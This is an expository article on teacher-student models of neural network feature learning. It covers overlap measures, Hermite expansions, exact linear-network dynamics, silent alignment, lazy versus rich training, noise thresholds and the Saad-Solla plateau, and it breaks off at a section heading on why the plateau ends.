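# Teacher-student models of feature learning: how a student network comes to align with its teacher's features

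## What a teacher-student model is and how alignment is measured

A teacher-student model is a controlled setting for studying how neural networks learn from data. The experimenter chooses and fixes the weights of one network, the teacher, and uses it to label every input. The experimenter then trains a second network, the student, from random weights to reproduce those labels. With photographs or text, nobody can say in advance which internal features a network should find. In a teacher-student model, the labels depend on the input only through the teacher's hidden units, and the experimenter knows all of their weights. The experimenter can therefore measure the student's progress numerically at each training step.

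The standard teacher-student model uses networks with one hidden layer. An input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of these numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function g, the activation, to the result. Common choices are ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and the S-shaped error function, erf. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units' outputs. A unit's incoming weights form a vector with d entries that defines a direction in input space, and the unit's response depends only on how far the input lies along that direction. In these models, a "feature" is such a direction, and feature learning means that the student's weight vectors turn towards the teacher's during training.

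Lightly changed, the notation of Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, is

teacher: y = Σ_n a_n g(t_n·x/√d), with n running from 1 to M

student: ŷ = Σ_i v_i g(w_i·x/√d), with i running from 1 to K

where t_n and w_i are the incoming weight vectors, and a_n and v_i the output weights. Some versions add random noise to y. Each coordinate of x is an independent draw from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Such inputs look the same from every direction, so if the student's weights come to favour one direction over another, the labels must be the cause. If K is at least M, some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly, and any error that remains on noiseless labels is the fault of the training and not of the student's size.

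The teacher-student set-up comes from the statistical physics of the 1980s. Physicists had been asking how many random input-label pairs a perceptron, a single threshold unit, can store. The answer is two per weight, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues recount in *Neural networks* (2023). Random labels contain no rule to learn. In 1989, according to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida introduced a companion problem in which a second perceptron, the teacher, produces the labels and the first, the student, has to recover the teacher.

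Much of the later literature treats this as an inference problem. In the general definition given by Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) in *Statistical physics of inference*, the teacher draws hidden values, generates data from them, and gives the student the data with full or partial information about how they were generated. The student then tries to recover the hidden values as accurately as possible. Work on feature learning uses the same set-up but studies what gradient descent, the ordinary training method, learns from such data and in what order.

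### Overlaps, and why the error needs nothing else

The natural way to compare two weight vectors is their inner product, scaled so that it does not grow with the dimension. Three matrices collect all the comparisons there are:

R_in = w_i·t_n/d (student unit i with teacher unit n)

Q_ik = w_i·w_k/d (two student units)

T_nm = t_n·t_m/d (two teacher units)

If the weight vectors have length √d, these overlaps are cosines, equal to 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. For vectors of other lengths, the cosine is R_in / √(Q_ii T_nn). Physicists call the entries order parameters, a term for a few large-scale quantities that summarise a system with very many parts.

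The error on fresh inputs, ε = ½E[(ŷ − y)²], depends on the hidden weights only through the matrices Q, R and T. The input enters both networks only through the K + M sums λ_i = w_i·x/√d and ρ_n = t_n·x/√d. These are weighted sums of the same independent Gaussian numbers, so they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, which is determined by their covariances. The covariance of λ_i and λ_k is the sum over coordinates a and b of w_ia w_kb E[x_a x_b]/d. Since E[x_a x_b] is one when a = b and zero otherwise, this sum equals w_i·w_k/d, which is Q_ik. Similarly, the covariance of λ_i and ρ_n is R_in, and that of ρ_n and ρ_m is T_nm. The error can therefore be computed by averaging over these K + M sums instead of the d-dimensional input.

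Multiplying out the square leaves terms of one kind, the average product of two units' activations. For g(z) = erf(z/√2) that average has a closed form. If the two sums have variances A and B and covariance C, it equals (2/π) arcsin[C/√((1 + A)(1 + B))]. With one student unit, one teacher unit, both of length √d and both with output weight one, the error is

ε = 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2)

which is 0.333 at R = 0, 0.17 at R = 0.5, 0.04 at R = 0.9 and zero at R = 1.

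In one experiment, Goldt and colleagues trained a student with four hidden units on a teacher with four, at d = 784. The student has 3,136 hidden weights, but R has only 16 entries, the symmetric matrix Q has only ten distinct ones, and T never changes. When d is large and training uses each example once, a closed set of equations describes how these 26 numbers and the output weights change during training. These equations are discussed with the plateau and specialization of equal-sized networks.

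An overlap has to be compared with what chance would produce. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero with variance 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates sum to one and, by symmetry, are equal on average. A random student unit therefore has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given teacher unit, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Its largest overlap with any of k teacher units is typically bigger, about √(2 log k) times that value. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) counts a student unit as aligned only if its overlap exceeds this chance maximum. For a hundred teacher units and d = 1,000, the threshold is roughly 0.1, so a best overlap of 0.08 is no evidence of learning.

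### Hermite polynomials

For activations other than erf it helps to split the function into pieces of increasing degree. The right pieces for Gaussian inputs are the Hermite polynomials:

He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z, He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

The Hermite polynomial He_k(z) is z^k minus its projection onto lower-degree polynomials under the standard Gaussian distribution. For a standard Gaussian z, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and the square of He_k averages to k!. An activation g can then be expanded as g(z) = Σ_k (c_k/k!) He_k(z), where the Hermite coefficient c_k is the average of g(z)He_k(z).

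Their usefulness for overlaps comes from one identity. For unit vectors u and v,

E[He_k(u·x) He_k(v·x)] = k! (u·v)^k

and the average is zero if the two degrees differ. The case k = 2 is easy to check. Write a = u·x and b = v·x, two standard Gaussians with correlation c = u·v. Then E[(a² − 1)(b² − 1)] = E[a²b²] − 1, and since E[a²b²] = 1 + 2c², the result is 2c², as the identity requires. Many authors, among them Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, divide He_k by √k! first, which removes the factorial from the identity and also changes the coefficients.

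For ReLU, the coefficients of degree one to four are 1/2, 0.399, 0 and −0.399, where 0.399 is 1/√(2π). *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) lists them in a table. The degree-three coefficient is zero because ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| is an even function, so the only odd component is the linear one. Degree k contributes c_k²/k! to the variance of the unit's output, so about 73% of that variance is linear, 23% is quadratic, and a little over 3% comes from degree four and above.

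If all weight vectors have length √d and all output weights equal one (a network of this kind is a soft committee machine), the identity turns the error into a sum over degrees:

ε = ½ Σ_k (c_k²/k!) [Σ_nm (T_nm)^k − 2 Σ_in (R_in)^k + Σ_ik (Q_ik)^k]

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt use this decomposition to track which part of the teacher a student has fitted at each point in training. It also shows why high-degree components are hard to learn from a random start. An overlap of 0.03 is squared in the quadratic term, giving about 0.001, and cubed in the cubic term, giving about 0.00003, so a cubic component in the labels has almost no effect on a unit that has not yet begun to align.

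### Matching units and matching subspaces

Reading alignment straight off R runs into a difficulty, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Student unit 3 may have settled on teacher unit 1, and shuffling the units of either network leaves its output unchanged. The usual remedy is to try every one-to-one pairing of student units with teacher units and keep the best. For networks of equal size the score is

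m = max over pairings π of (1/K) Σ_i R_i,π(i)

so that m = 1 means that the student is the teacher with its units in some order. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt also use a version with squared overlaps, which measures alignment regardless of sign. That version suits even activations such as |z|, for which a unit pointing along −t_n does the same job as one pointing along t_n. Because m is a maximum, a random student scores a little above zero.

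A weaker measure compares each student unit with the subspace spanned by the teacher's weight vectors, rather than with individual teacher units. It is the fraction of the student vector's squared length that lies inside that subspace, and it equals 1 if the unit responds only to directions that matter for the labels. If the teacher's vectors are perpendicular to one another, the fraction is the sum of the student vector's squared cosines with them. For a random unit, it is about M/d. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2024) tracks a closely related quantity, the squared length inside the subspace divided by the squared length outside it. The fraction becomes useless once the teacher has d linearly independent units, because the subspace is then the whole input space and every student scores 1.

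A student can have a perfect share without having found any teacher unit. Suppose two teacher units read off the first two coordinates, x_1 and x_2, and the activation is He_2, so the teacher computes x_1² + x_2² − 2. A student whose units read (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and (x_1 − x_2)/√2 computes the same function. Its error is zero on every input, although each of its units sits at 45 degrees to the nearest teacher unit, with an overlap of 0.71. Any other rotation within the plane also gives zero error. Ren and Lee conclude that no training method can recover the individual directions from a purely quadratic target of this kind, because the labels do not depend on them. A degree-four component does distinguish this student from one that matches the teacher's units. The fourth powers of the entries sum to 2 for T and 2 for Q but only 1 for R, so the bracket in the error formula is 2, whereas a matched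 student would get zero.

ReLU has a linear component as well, which rules out most rotations, since the student's weight vectors must also add up to the same total as the teacher's. With three units there is still room to turn. Let the teacher's units read x_1, x_2 and x_3, and give the student units these weights on the three coordinates:

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Like the teacher's vectors, the student's have unit length, are perpendicular to one another and sum to (1, 1, 1). The student therefore reproduces the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher exactly and differs from it only in the components of degree four and above. The measures below are for ReLU units with output weights of one and d = 1,000.

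| Student | Best matching m | Share in the teacher's subspace | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random unit vectors | about 0.02 | about 0.003 | about 1.0 |
| Rotated, as above | 0.67 | 1 | 0.024 |
| Teacher's units in another order | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Predicting the teacher's average output for every input would give an error of 0.51, so the rotated student accounts for about 95% of the variance in the labels, even though each of its units is equally close to two teacher units. The gap between test error and overlap is even larger in wide networks. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt show that when teacher and student have hundreds of units and the student has fitted the linear and quadratic parts, its weight matrix can equal the teacher's up to a rotation that mixes all the units, with individual overlaps no larger than expected by chance. Test error alone is not enough to distinguish such a student from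 one that is close to finding the teacher's units.

### Lazy training, online training and gradient flow

A network can also reduce its error without its features changing much. In the lazy regime, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values throughout training. The network then behaves like a fixed collection of random features, and training adjusts only how those features are weighted. This is a kernel method, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Which regime a network falls into depends on its width, its learning rate and above all the scale of its initial weights, as linear networks show most clearly. In a teacher-student model, the overlaps distinguish the two regimes, because feature learning increases R or the share of weight inside the teacher's subspace, while in a lazy student R stays near 1/√d even as the error falls.

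The error can fall a long way in the lazy regime. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt point out that a kernel method trained on the order of d² examples learns exactly the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher. For a ReLU teacher with perpendicular units, those parts account for nearly 97% of the variance in the labels. A student that explains 95% of the variance may therefore have learned no features, so low test error alone is not good evidence of feature learning.

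In online SGD (stochastic gradient descent, also called one-pass SGD), the experimenter draws a new input at every step, computes the teacher's label, moves the student's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error on that example, and then discards the example. The number of steps therefore equals the number of examples. The current weights are independent of the next input, so the Gaussian argument that gives the error also applies to each training step. Goldt and colleagues proved, for smooth bounded activations and networks of fixed width, that over a training time proportional to d, the overlaps in an actual run stay within order 1/√d of the solution of a set of differential equations.

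Training on a fixed dataset breaks that independence. From the second pass on, the weights already depend on the training examples, so the sums λ_i on those examples no longer have the covariances Q and R, and the training error can drop below the error on new inputs. Dynamical mean-field theory, from physics, covers this case, but Gabrié and colleagues describe its equations as much more complicated. Zhou, Xu and colleagues do analyse a fixed dataset, and in one of their simulations a student with 250 units learns from 50,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt call online training only an approximation for image classification, where examples recur many times, but close to current practice for large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or twice.

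Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, so that the weights follow the differential equation dw/dt = −(gradient of the error). The error can be measured on a fixed dataset or averaged over all possible inputs. In the second case, as ICLR Blogposts' *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* explains, smaller steps mean more examples per unit of training time, so the noise from individual examples averages out.

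Results for gradient flow are in units of time, and converting them to numbers of examples requires knowing how large a step the noise allows. For a teacher with M perpendicular units and a quadratic component, Ren and Lee calculate that gradient flow takes at most about ¼ log(d/M) units of time to bring a fixed fraction of a student unit's weight into the teacher's subspace. This is just over one unit of time for d = 1,000 and M = 10. In their theorem for online SGD, the step size must shrink at least as fast as 1/d, so the number of examples grows at least in proportion to d, even though the flow time hardly changes.

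## A linear teacher and a two-layer linear student

Without activation functions, the teacher reduces to a matrix B, which turns an input x into outputs y = Bx. The student becomes a product of two matrices, ŷ = W₂W₁x, and the rows of W₁ are the incoming weights of its hidden units. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) points out that the hidden layer adds nothing to what the student can compute, because a single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would give the same outputs. The hidden layer does change how the student learns, and the equations for its learning have an exact solution.

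Any matrix splits into singular modes:

B = Σ_α s_α u_α v_αᵀ

Mode α takes the input's component along a unit vector v_α, multiplies it by a strength s_α, and outputs that multiple of the pattern u_α. The v_α are perpendicular to one another, as are the u_α. The teacher's output depends on the input only through its components along the v_α, so these are the features the student has to find.

### The equation for one mode

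Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved gradient flow for whitened inputs, which have the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The weights then follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(B − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (B − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Suppose the starting weights already line up with the teacher's modes, so that each v_α feeds a hidden-layer direction of its own, which in turn feeds only u_α. The modes then do not interact, and two numbers describe each of them: p, the weight from v into the hidden layer, and q, the weight from there to u. They obey

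τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The student's strength in the mode is a = pq, and the product rule gives

τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a)

The difference p² − q² never changes, because p and q contribute equal amounts to its two terms. If p and q start equal they stay equal, so p² + q² = 2a and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the equation of logistic growth. From a starting strength a₀, its solution is the S-shaped curve

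a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

The strength first grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, then levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time (τ/(2s)) ln(s/a₀ − 1), so the student learns stronger modes first. With a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 reaches half strength at about 1.3τ and a mode with s = 1 at about 3.5τ.

A one-layer student, by contrast, has a single matrix W that follows τ dW/dt = B − W. Each mode therefore obeys τ da/dt = s − a, and the remaining gap between a and s shrinks by a factor of e in every interval τ, whatever the value of s. The table gives the fraction of its final strength that each mode has reached.

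| Time | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3.5τ | 100% | 52% | 97% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The two-layer student's error, ½Σ(s − a)², starts at 5, drops to about 0.5 when the student learns the strong mode, and stays there until it learns the weak one. The one-layer student's error falls along a single smooth exponential. The flat stretches come from the factor p² + q². When both weights are near zero, each layer receives only a small gradient through the other. The point p = q = 0 is a saddle, where the gradient vanishes although the error is not at a minimum.

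The aligned start is a strong assumption. From other starting weights, the modes compete for the hidden units, and Saxe and colleagues could not solve the equations in general. They simulated a student with 32 hidden units and small random weights, and found that the formula approximated its learning curves well, with some delay. A version with tanh activations gave similar curves, although they expected this to depend on the task. If the student has fewer hidden units than the teacher has modes, it ends with as many of the strongest modes as it has hidden units, and every other fixed point is a saddle.

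### Alignment before the fall in loss

Real training starts from random directions, so the student's weights must turn toward the v_α as well as grow along them. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, showed that when the initial weights are small, they turn first, while the loss is still flat, and only then grow. They named this effect silent alignment.

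The mechanism is easiest to see for a teacher with one output, y = s v·x. Let p_i be the part of unit i's incoming weights that lies along v, and q_i its output weight. While the student's output is still tiny, the gap between teacher and student is simply the teacher, so

τ dp_i/dt = s q_i

τ dq_i/dt = s p_i

The sum p_i + q_i grows as e^(st/τ) and the difference decays. The unit's incoming weights perpendicular to v hardly change, so the unit rotates as its component along v grows. A unit whose sum starts out negative turns towards −v and acquires a negative output weight, so its contribution to the output is the same.

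This rotation does not depend on the initial scale. If every starting weight is ten times smaller, the growing component and the static ones are all ten times smaller, and the angle is the same at each moment. The loss, however, depends on the absolute size of the weights. Take a student with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, a teacher with s = 1, incoming weight vectors of length about σ, and output weights of about σ/√1000. A typical unit reaches an overlap of 0.7 with v after about 3.8τ, for any small σ. The student's output reaches half the teacher's strength at about 5τ if σ = 0.01 and at about 9.6τ if σ = 0.0001. With σ = 0.0001, the strength at 3.8τ is still only about 0.00001, so a plot of the loss would look flat while the hidden units did most of their turning.

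After alignment, the network's tangent kernel keeps its shape and grows only in scale. Atanasov and colleagues proved that such a network ends up learning nearly the same function as kernel regression with the network's final kernel. A student can therefore learn features and still end up as a kernel method, using a kernel shaped by training.

Alignment and growth are harder to separate when there are several modes, because the weakest mode has to align before the strongest begins to grow. This requires 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max) ln(s_max/a₀). In the worked example above, the two sides are 1 and 2.7, which is a small margin. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) treats the demanding case in which the number of modes, the number of hidden units and the input dimension all grow together. The student starts with its output weights at zero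 and its incoming weights in random perpendicular directions, with squared length 2ρ. As ρ shrinks, the student's directions still align in a time that does not depend on ρ. After a time c ln(1/ρ), in units of τ, the student has recovered the modes stronger than 1/(2c), provided it has enough hidden units. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, it recovers modes of strength 1 at about t = 9 and modes of strength 0.5 at about t = 18. Simulations in 500 dimensions followed these predictions. Since the modes form a continuum, the steps merge into a smooth descent, as they do for linear networks trained on power-law data.

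Whitening matters a good deal here because, if the inputs have covariance Σ, early training pushes the hidden units along Σv rather than v. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and v lies halfway between the two axes. The hidden units first turn to a direction 31 degrees away from v, and then have to turn back toward v while the loss is falling. In ReLU networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, Atanasov and colleagues likewise found that the kernel's alignment with the labels kept changing while the loss fell unless they whitened the images. On whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, this alignment settled at around t = 50, and the loss began to fall at around t = 300.

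In a two-layer student, halving the initial scale σ delays the fall in loss by a fixed amount, about 0.7τ/s. With L ≥ 3 weight matrices, the time before the loss falls grows as σ^−(L−2), so halving σ in a three-layer student roughly doubles it. The alignment time in these deeper students grows in the same proportion, and Atanasov and colleagues could show only by simulation that alignment still happens before the loss falls.

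### From small weights to lazy training

When the initial weights are large, the student's units barely need to turn to fit the teacher. In the example with 1,000 hidden units and σ = 1, the student fits the teacher after each unit moves only a few hundredths of its own length, because so many units share the change. This is the lazy regime, in which the overlaps stay near chance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast with ReLU units, reproducing an experiment from earlier work by Lénaïc Chizat and others. The experiment trains a student with 200 units on a teacher with three, in two dimensions, and multiplies the student's output by a constant. The student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions with a multiplier of 0.1, but barely moved with a multiplier of 30, though the loss still fell.

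The single-mode equation already contains both regimes. Let λ = q² − p², the constant imbalance between the layers. Since (p² + q²)² = λ² + 4a², the equation for general λ is

τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a)

For λ = 0 this is the logistic equation. When λ is large, whether positive or negative, it becomes τ da/dt = |λ|(s − a), which is the one-layer equation sped up by a factor of |λ|, and every mode approaches its final strength at the same exponential rate. Intermediate values of λ give behavior between these two cases. With λ = 2 and a starting strength of zero, the modes with s = 3 and s = 1 reach half strength at 0.27τ and 0.33τ, a ratio of 1.2, compared with 2.6 in the balanced example.

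Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended this from one mode to the whole network, building on Kenji Fukumizu's 1998 solution. In their formula, the starting weights need not align with the teacher, but W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ must equal λ times the identity matrix, which is approximately true of wide networks with a common random initialization. The formula also requires whitened inputs and as many hidden units as the smaller of the input and output dimensions.

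In the exact solution, a student's loss can follow the exponential curve of lazy training, in which weights barely move, even though its first layer learns the teacher's structure. This happens when λ is large and positive, so that the output weights are large and the incoming weights small. At the end of training, each v_α enters the hidden layer with weight about s_α/√λ. If λ is large and negative, the first layer has the large weights and treats all input directions alike. These two students can be distinguished by their overlaps with the teacher but not by their loss curves. When both layers start from large random weights, neither acquires any structure.

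The network's shape matters too. If a student has more inputs than hidden units and its first layer starts with larger weights than its output layer, the output layer trains first. But the teacher's v_α usually lie outside the span of the initial incoming weights, so the output layer alone cannot fit the teacher, and the first layer's weights must eventually change direction. Dominé and colleagues found that such networks begin lazily and learn features after a delay that grows with |λ|.

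### Which modes survive noise

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, added noise to the labels from a teacher with only a few modes. Their training set has as many examples as input dimensions, N, and the inputs are perpendicular to one another. The student then learns from B + Z, where B is the teacher's matrix and Z is a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/N. The singular values of Z alone are spread between 1 − √A and 1 + √A, where A is the number of outputs divided by the number of input dimensions and is at most 1.

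A teacher mode is detectable in this matrix only if its strength s exceeds A^(1/4). Below that threshold, the leading directions of the data have zero overlap with the teacher's in high dimensions. Above it, one singular value is larger than those produced by noise. This value also exceeds s, and its singular vector points partly along v. With as many outputs as inputs, the threshold is 1, the singular value is s + 1/s, and the overlap with v is √(1 − 1/s²). The last column below uses the S-shaped curve with a₀ = 0.001.

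| Teacher's strength | Strength in the data | Overlap with v | Student reaches half strength at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 | 1.2τ |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 | 1.8τ |
| 1 or less | lost in the noise | 0 | never |
| Strongest noise mode | 2 | 0 | 1.9τ |

The student can no longer learn the mode with s = 1, which it learned slowly from clean labels. It learns the other two before it starts to fit the noise, the stronger one well before and the weaker one only just before. Lampinen and Ganguli describe learning as a wave that sweeps from large singular values to small ones. Test error falls as the wave passes the teacher's modes and rises when it enters the noise, so there is a best time to stop training.

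Even at the best moment, the test error for the teacher with a single mode of strength 3 is 21% of the variance in the teacher's outputs, because the direction in the data is slightly wrong and training can't correct it. The ideal strength along that direction is 2.67, but training pushes the student past it towards 3.33. With several modes, gradient descent cannot stop each at its own best point, and a direct calculation that shrinks each singular value separately provably does at least as well. These formulas assume that the student's singular vectors match the data's from the start. In simulations with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, randomly initialized students reached almost the same lowest error slightly later. Leaky ReLU networks went through the same stages but overfitted sooner.

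### A signal that appears and then disappears

In Lampinen and Ganguli's model, a strong enough teacher mode remains detectable in the student's weights after the student has fit the noise. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, found that this can fail when the inputs have unequal variances. Their student has a single layer, and its weight matrix starts random. The teacher has one mode, θvvᵀ. They add the student's matrix to its transpose and check whether one eigenvalue lies outside the continuous band that the noise produces. If it does, its eigenvector has a nonzero overlap with v. Random matrix theorists call the point where the eigenvalue separates from the band the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché.

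In the main example, half of the input directions have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01. The student fits the first half in a time of about 1 and the second in about 100. The label noise is the same size throughout, but fitting it along a low-variance direction takes weights ten times larger. The teacher's signal therefore appears early in training, through the fast directions, while noise keeps accumulating in the slow ones. For θ = 6, an eigenvalue leaves the band and later sinks back into it. The teacher's contribution to the weights still tends to θvvᵀ, but the noise grows until the leading eigenvector no longer points near v.

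For a given θ, the signal may never appear, may appear and persist, or may be visible only for a window of training. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that these are the only possibilities. They prove that the window closes as the variances become equal, and their numerical phase diagrams show a window only when the variances differ enough. Within the window, the squared overlap with v rises to a peak and then falls back to zero, so there is a best stopping time for finding the feature. With one example per input dimension, the signal is never detectable for θ below about 1.7. With one example per hundred dimensions, this threshold is about 41.

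The effect does not depend on having two variances. With a continuous power-law spread of variances, signals of θ = 2 and 3 became detectable and then faded, while θ = 10 stayed detectable. In a two-layer tanh network, an eigenvalue aligned with the teacher left the noise band in both layers at the same time and later returned. In a small attention model, only the value matrix, which enters the output linearly, behaved this way. The key matrix also had isolated eigenvalues, but their directions were perpendicular to the teacher's. An eigenvalue outside the noise band is therefore not proof of a learned feature without a check of its direction.

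### Hidden units without an identity

A linear student finds the teacher's modes without assigning them to particular hidden units. Its output depends only on the product W₂W₁, and for any rotation R of the hidden layer,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)

The rotated student computes the same function, has the same error and, under gradient flow, follows the rotated version of the same path. For the teacher with strengths 3 and 1, one solution for a balanced student with two hidden units has input weights √3 v₁ and v₂. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees changes these weights to (√3 v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (√3 v₁ − v₂)/√2. Each unit then has an overlap of 0.87 with v₁ and ±0.5 with v₂. The random starting weights determine the rotation, so independently trained students learn the same modes but with different hidden units. If the teacher is itself a two-layer linear network, its hidden units cannot be recovered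 either, like those of the quadratic teacher with two perpendicular units.

In linear networks, the share of a student's weights inside the teacher's subspace is therefore still a meaningful measure, but a unit-by-unit matching score is not. Linear networks also have no specialization stage, in which individual student units become strongly aligned with individual teacher units.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, use "specialisation" more loosely and find it in a linear network. Their student has two hidden units and one output, and the teacher has a single mode. If one unit starts with a much larger output weight than incoming weights, and the other is more nearly balanced, the first can fit the whole teacher before the second has begun to learn. The unequal start breaks the symmetry between the units and determines which one learns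 the teacher. It does not assign the units to different features, because the task has only one, and the idle unit would have turned to the same direction had it learned anything.

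## A student of the same size as its teacher: the plateau and specialization

With most nonlinear activations, unlike in linear networks, the labels depend on the individual teacher units, so the student has to match each one. The physicists David Saad and Sara Solla described how this happens in their 1995 paper *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, which reduced the training of a small nonlinear student to a short list of differential equations.

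The teacher and student are both soft committee machines with K hidden units, activation g(z) = erf(z/√2) and output weights fixed at one. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length √d, so T is the identity matrix. The labels contain no noise, and the student trains by online SGD. The student's weight vectors start short, with Q_ii between 0 and 0.5, so R_in is a cosine only once they have grown to length √d.

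### The equations for the overlaps

After each example, every student unit moves along the input x:

w_i ← w_i + (η/√d) δ_i x, with δ_i = (y − ŷ) g′(λ_i)

Here η is the learning rate and g′ is the derivative of the activation, which is largest at zero, so an example that saturates a unit hardly moves it. The inner product of this update with t_n, divided by d, gives the change in the overlap R_in, which is (η/d) δ_i ρ_n. A single example therefore changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/d. Over many examples the random parts of these changes average out, and only their mean matters. Saad and Solla measured time as α, the number of examples divided by the input dimension, and for large d they obtained

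dR_in/dα = η⟨δ_i ρ_n⟩

dQ_ik/dα = η⟨δ_i λ_k⟩ + η⟨δ_k λ_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

where the angled brackets are averages over new inputs. Written out, the first equation has two parts:

dR_in/dα = η [Σ_m ⟨g′(λ_i) ρ_n g(ρ_m)⟩ − Σ_j ⟨g′(λ_i) ρ_n g(λ_j)⟩]

The first sum is the pull of the teacher's labels on unit i in the direction of t_n, and the second is how much of that pull the student's own output already cancels. The two sums are equal when the student reproduces the teacher. In the equation for Q, the first two terms are the same kind of average correction, and for i = k they describe how the length of a unit's weight vector changes.

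The last term, proportional to η², comes from noise. Each update adds a vector in the direction of a random input, and nearly all of that vector is perpendicular to the student's and teacher's weights. The perpendicular part does not change R, but it always lengthens w_i. One update adds η²δ_i²|x|²/d² to Q_ii, and since |x|² is close to d, this is of order 1/d, like the other terms. The noise term therefore remains as d grows and is negligible only when the learning rate is small.

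The averages involve at most four Gaussian variables, whose covariances are entries of Q, R and T, so the right-hand sides contain nothing but the order parameters themselves. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, give all of them in closed form for erf units. The average that appears in the equation for R is

⟨g′(u) v g(w)⟩ = (2/π) [C_vw(1 + C_uu) − C_uv C_uw] / [(1 + C_uu) √((1 + C_uu)(1 + C_ww) − C_uw²)]

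where C_uv is the covariance of u and v, and so on. For three student and three teacher units there are 15 equations, nine for R and six for Q, whatever the value of d.

### Three units learning from three

In their worked example, Saad and Solla set K = 3 and η = 0.1. They drew the initial overlaps between different vectors uniformly from [0, 10⁻¹²] and solved the equations numerically. The error starts between 0.5 and 0.82, depending on the initial lengths. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5.

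At first all three student units move the same way, because with the overlaps R near zero, each is pulled equally toward all three teacher units. Each overlap grows by about 0.04 per unit of α, so it takes about six units of α to reach 0.258. The student then reaches a plateau, where every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit and the error stops falling.

The values on this plateau follow from the equations if the η² term is dropped. Suppose that every student vector equals R times the sum of the teacher's vectors. Each then has squared length KR², and so does the overlap C between any two of them, so Q = C = KR². Setting dR/dα to zero gives

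(2K − 1)Q² + (2K − 2)Q − 1 = 0

and the only positive solution is Q = 1/(2K − 1). For K = 3 this means Q = C = 0.2 and R = 1/√15 = 0.258, with an error of 0.0203.

On the plateau, the student accounts for 96% of the variance in the labels, and its units lie entirely in the teacher's subspace. The cosine between every student unit and every teacher unit is 0.258/√0.2 = 0.58, so no student unit has begun to specialize in a particular teacher unit. All three student units compute the same function of the sum of the teacher's inputs, which is enough to fit the linear component of the labels and a little of the rest.

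At η = 0.1 the overlaps C agree with the prediction of 0.2, but the student's vectors are slightly longer than predicted, with Q = 0.2 + Δ. Δ is the squared length of the part of each vector that lies outside the teacher's subspace, where noise from individual examples keeps adding to it. Δ increases with the learning rate and raises the plateau error by about 0.81Δ for three units, so an excess of 0.01 would raise the error from 0.020 to 0.028.

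Eventually the student units begin to differ and specialize, as each one's overlap with one teacher unit grows and its overlaps with the other two shrink. The error then falls exponentially towards zero, while R approaches the identity matrix, up to the order of its rows. The table shows the example at each stage. The third row is calculated for a point early in the escape from the plateau, using a student whose vectors stay in the teacher's subspace.

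| Stage | Overlap with own teacher unit | Overlap with the other two | Q | C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | about 0 | about 0 | 0 to 0.5 | about 0 | 0.5 to 0.82 |
| Plateau | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0203 |
| Escape under way | 0.358 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.0192 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the plateau ends

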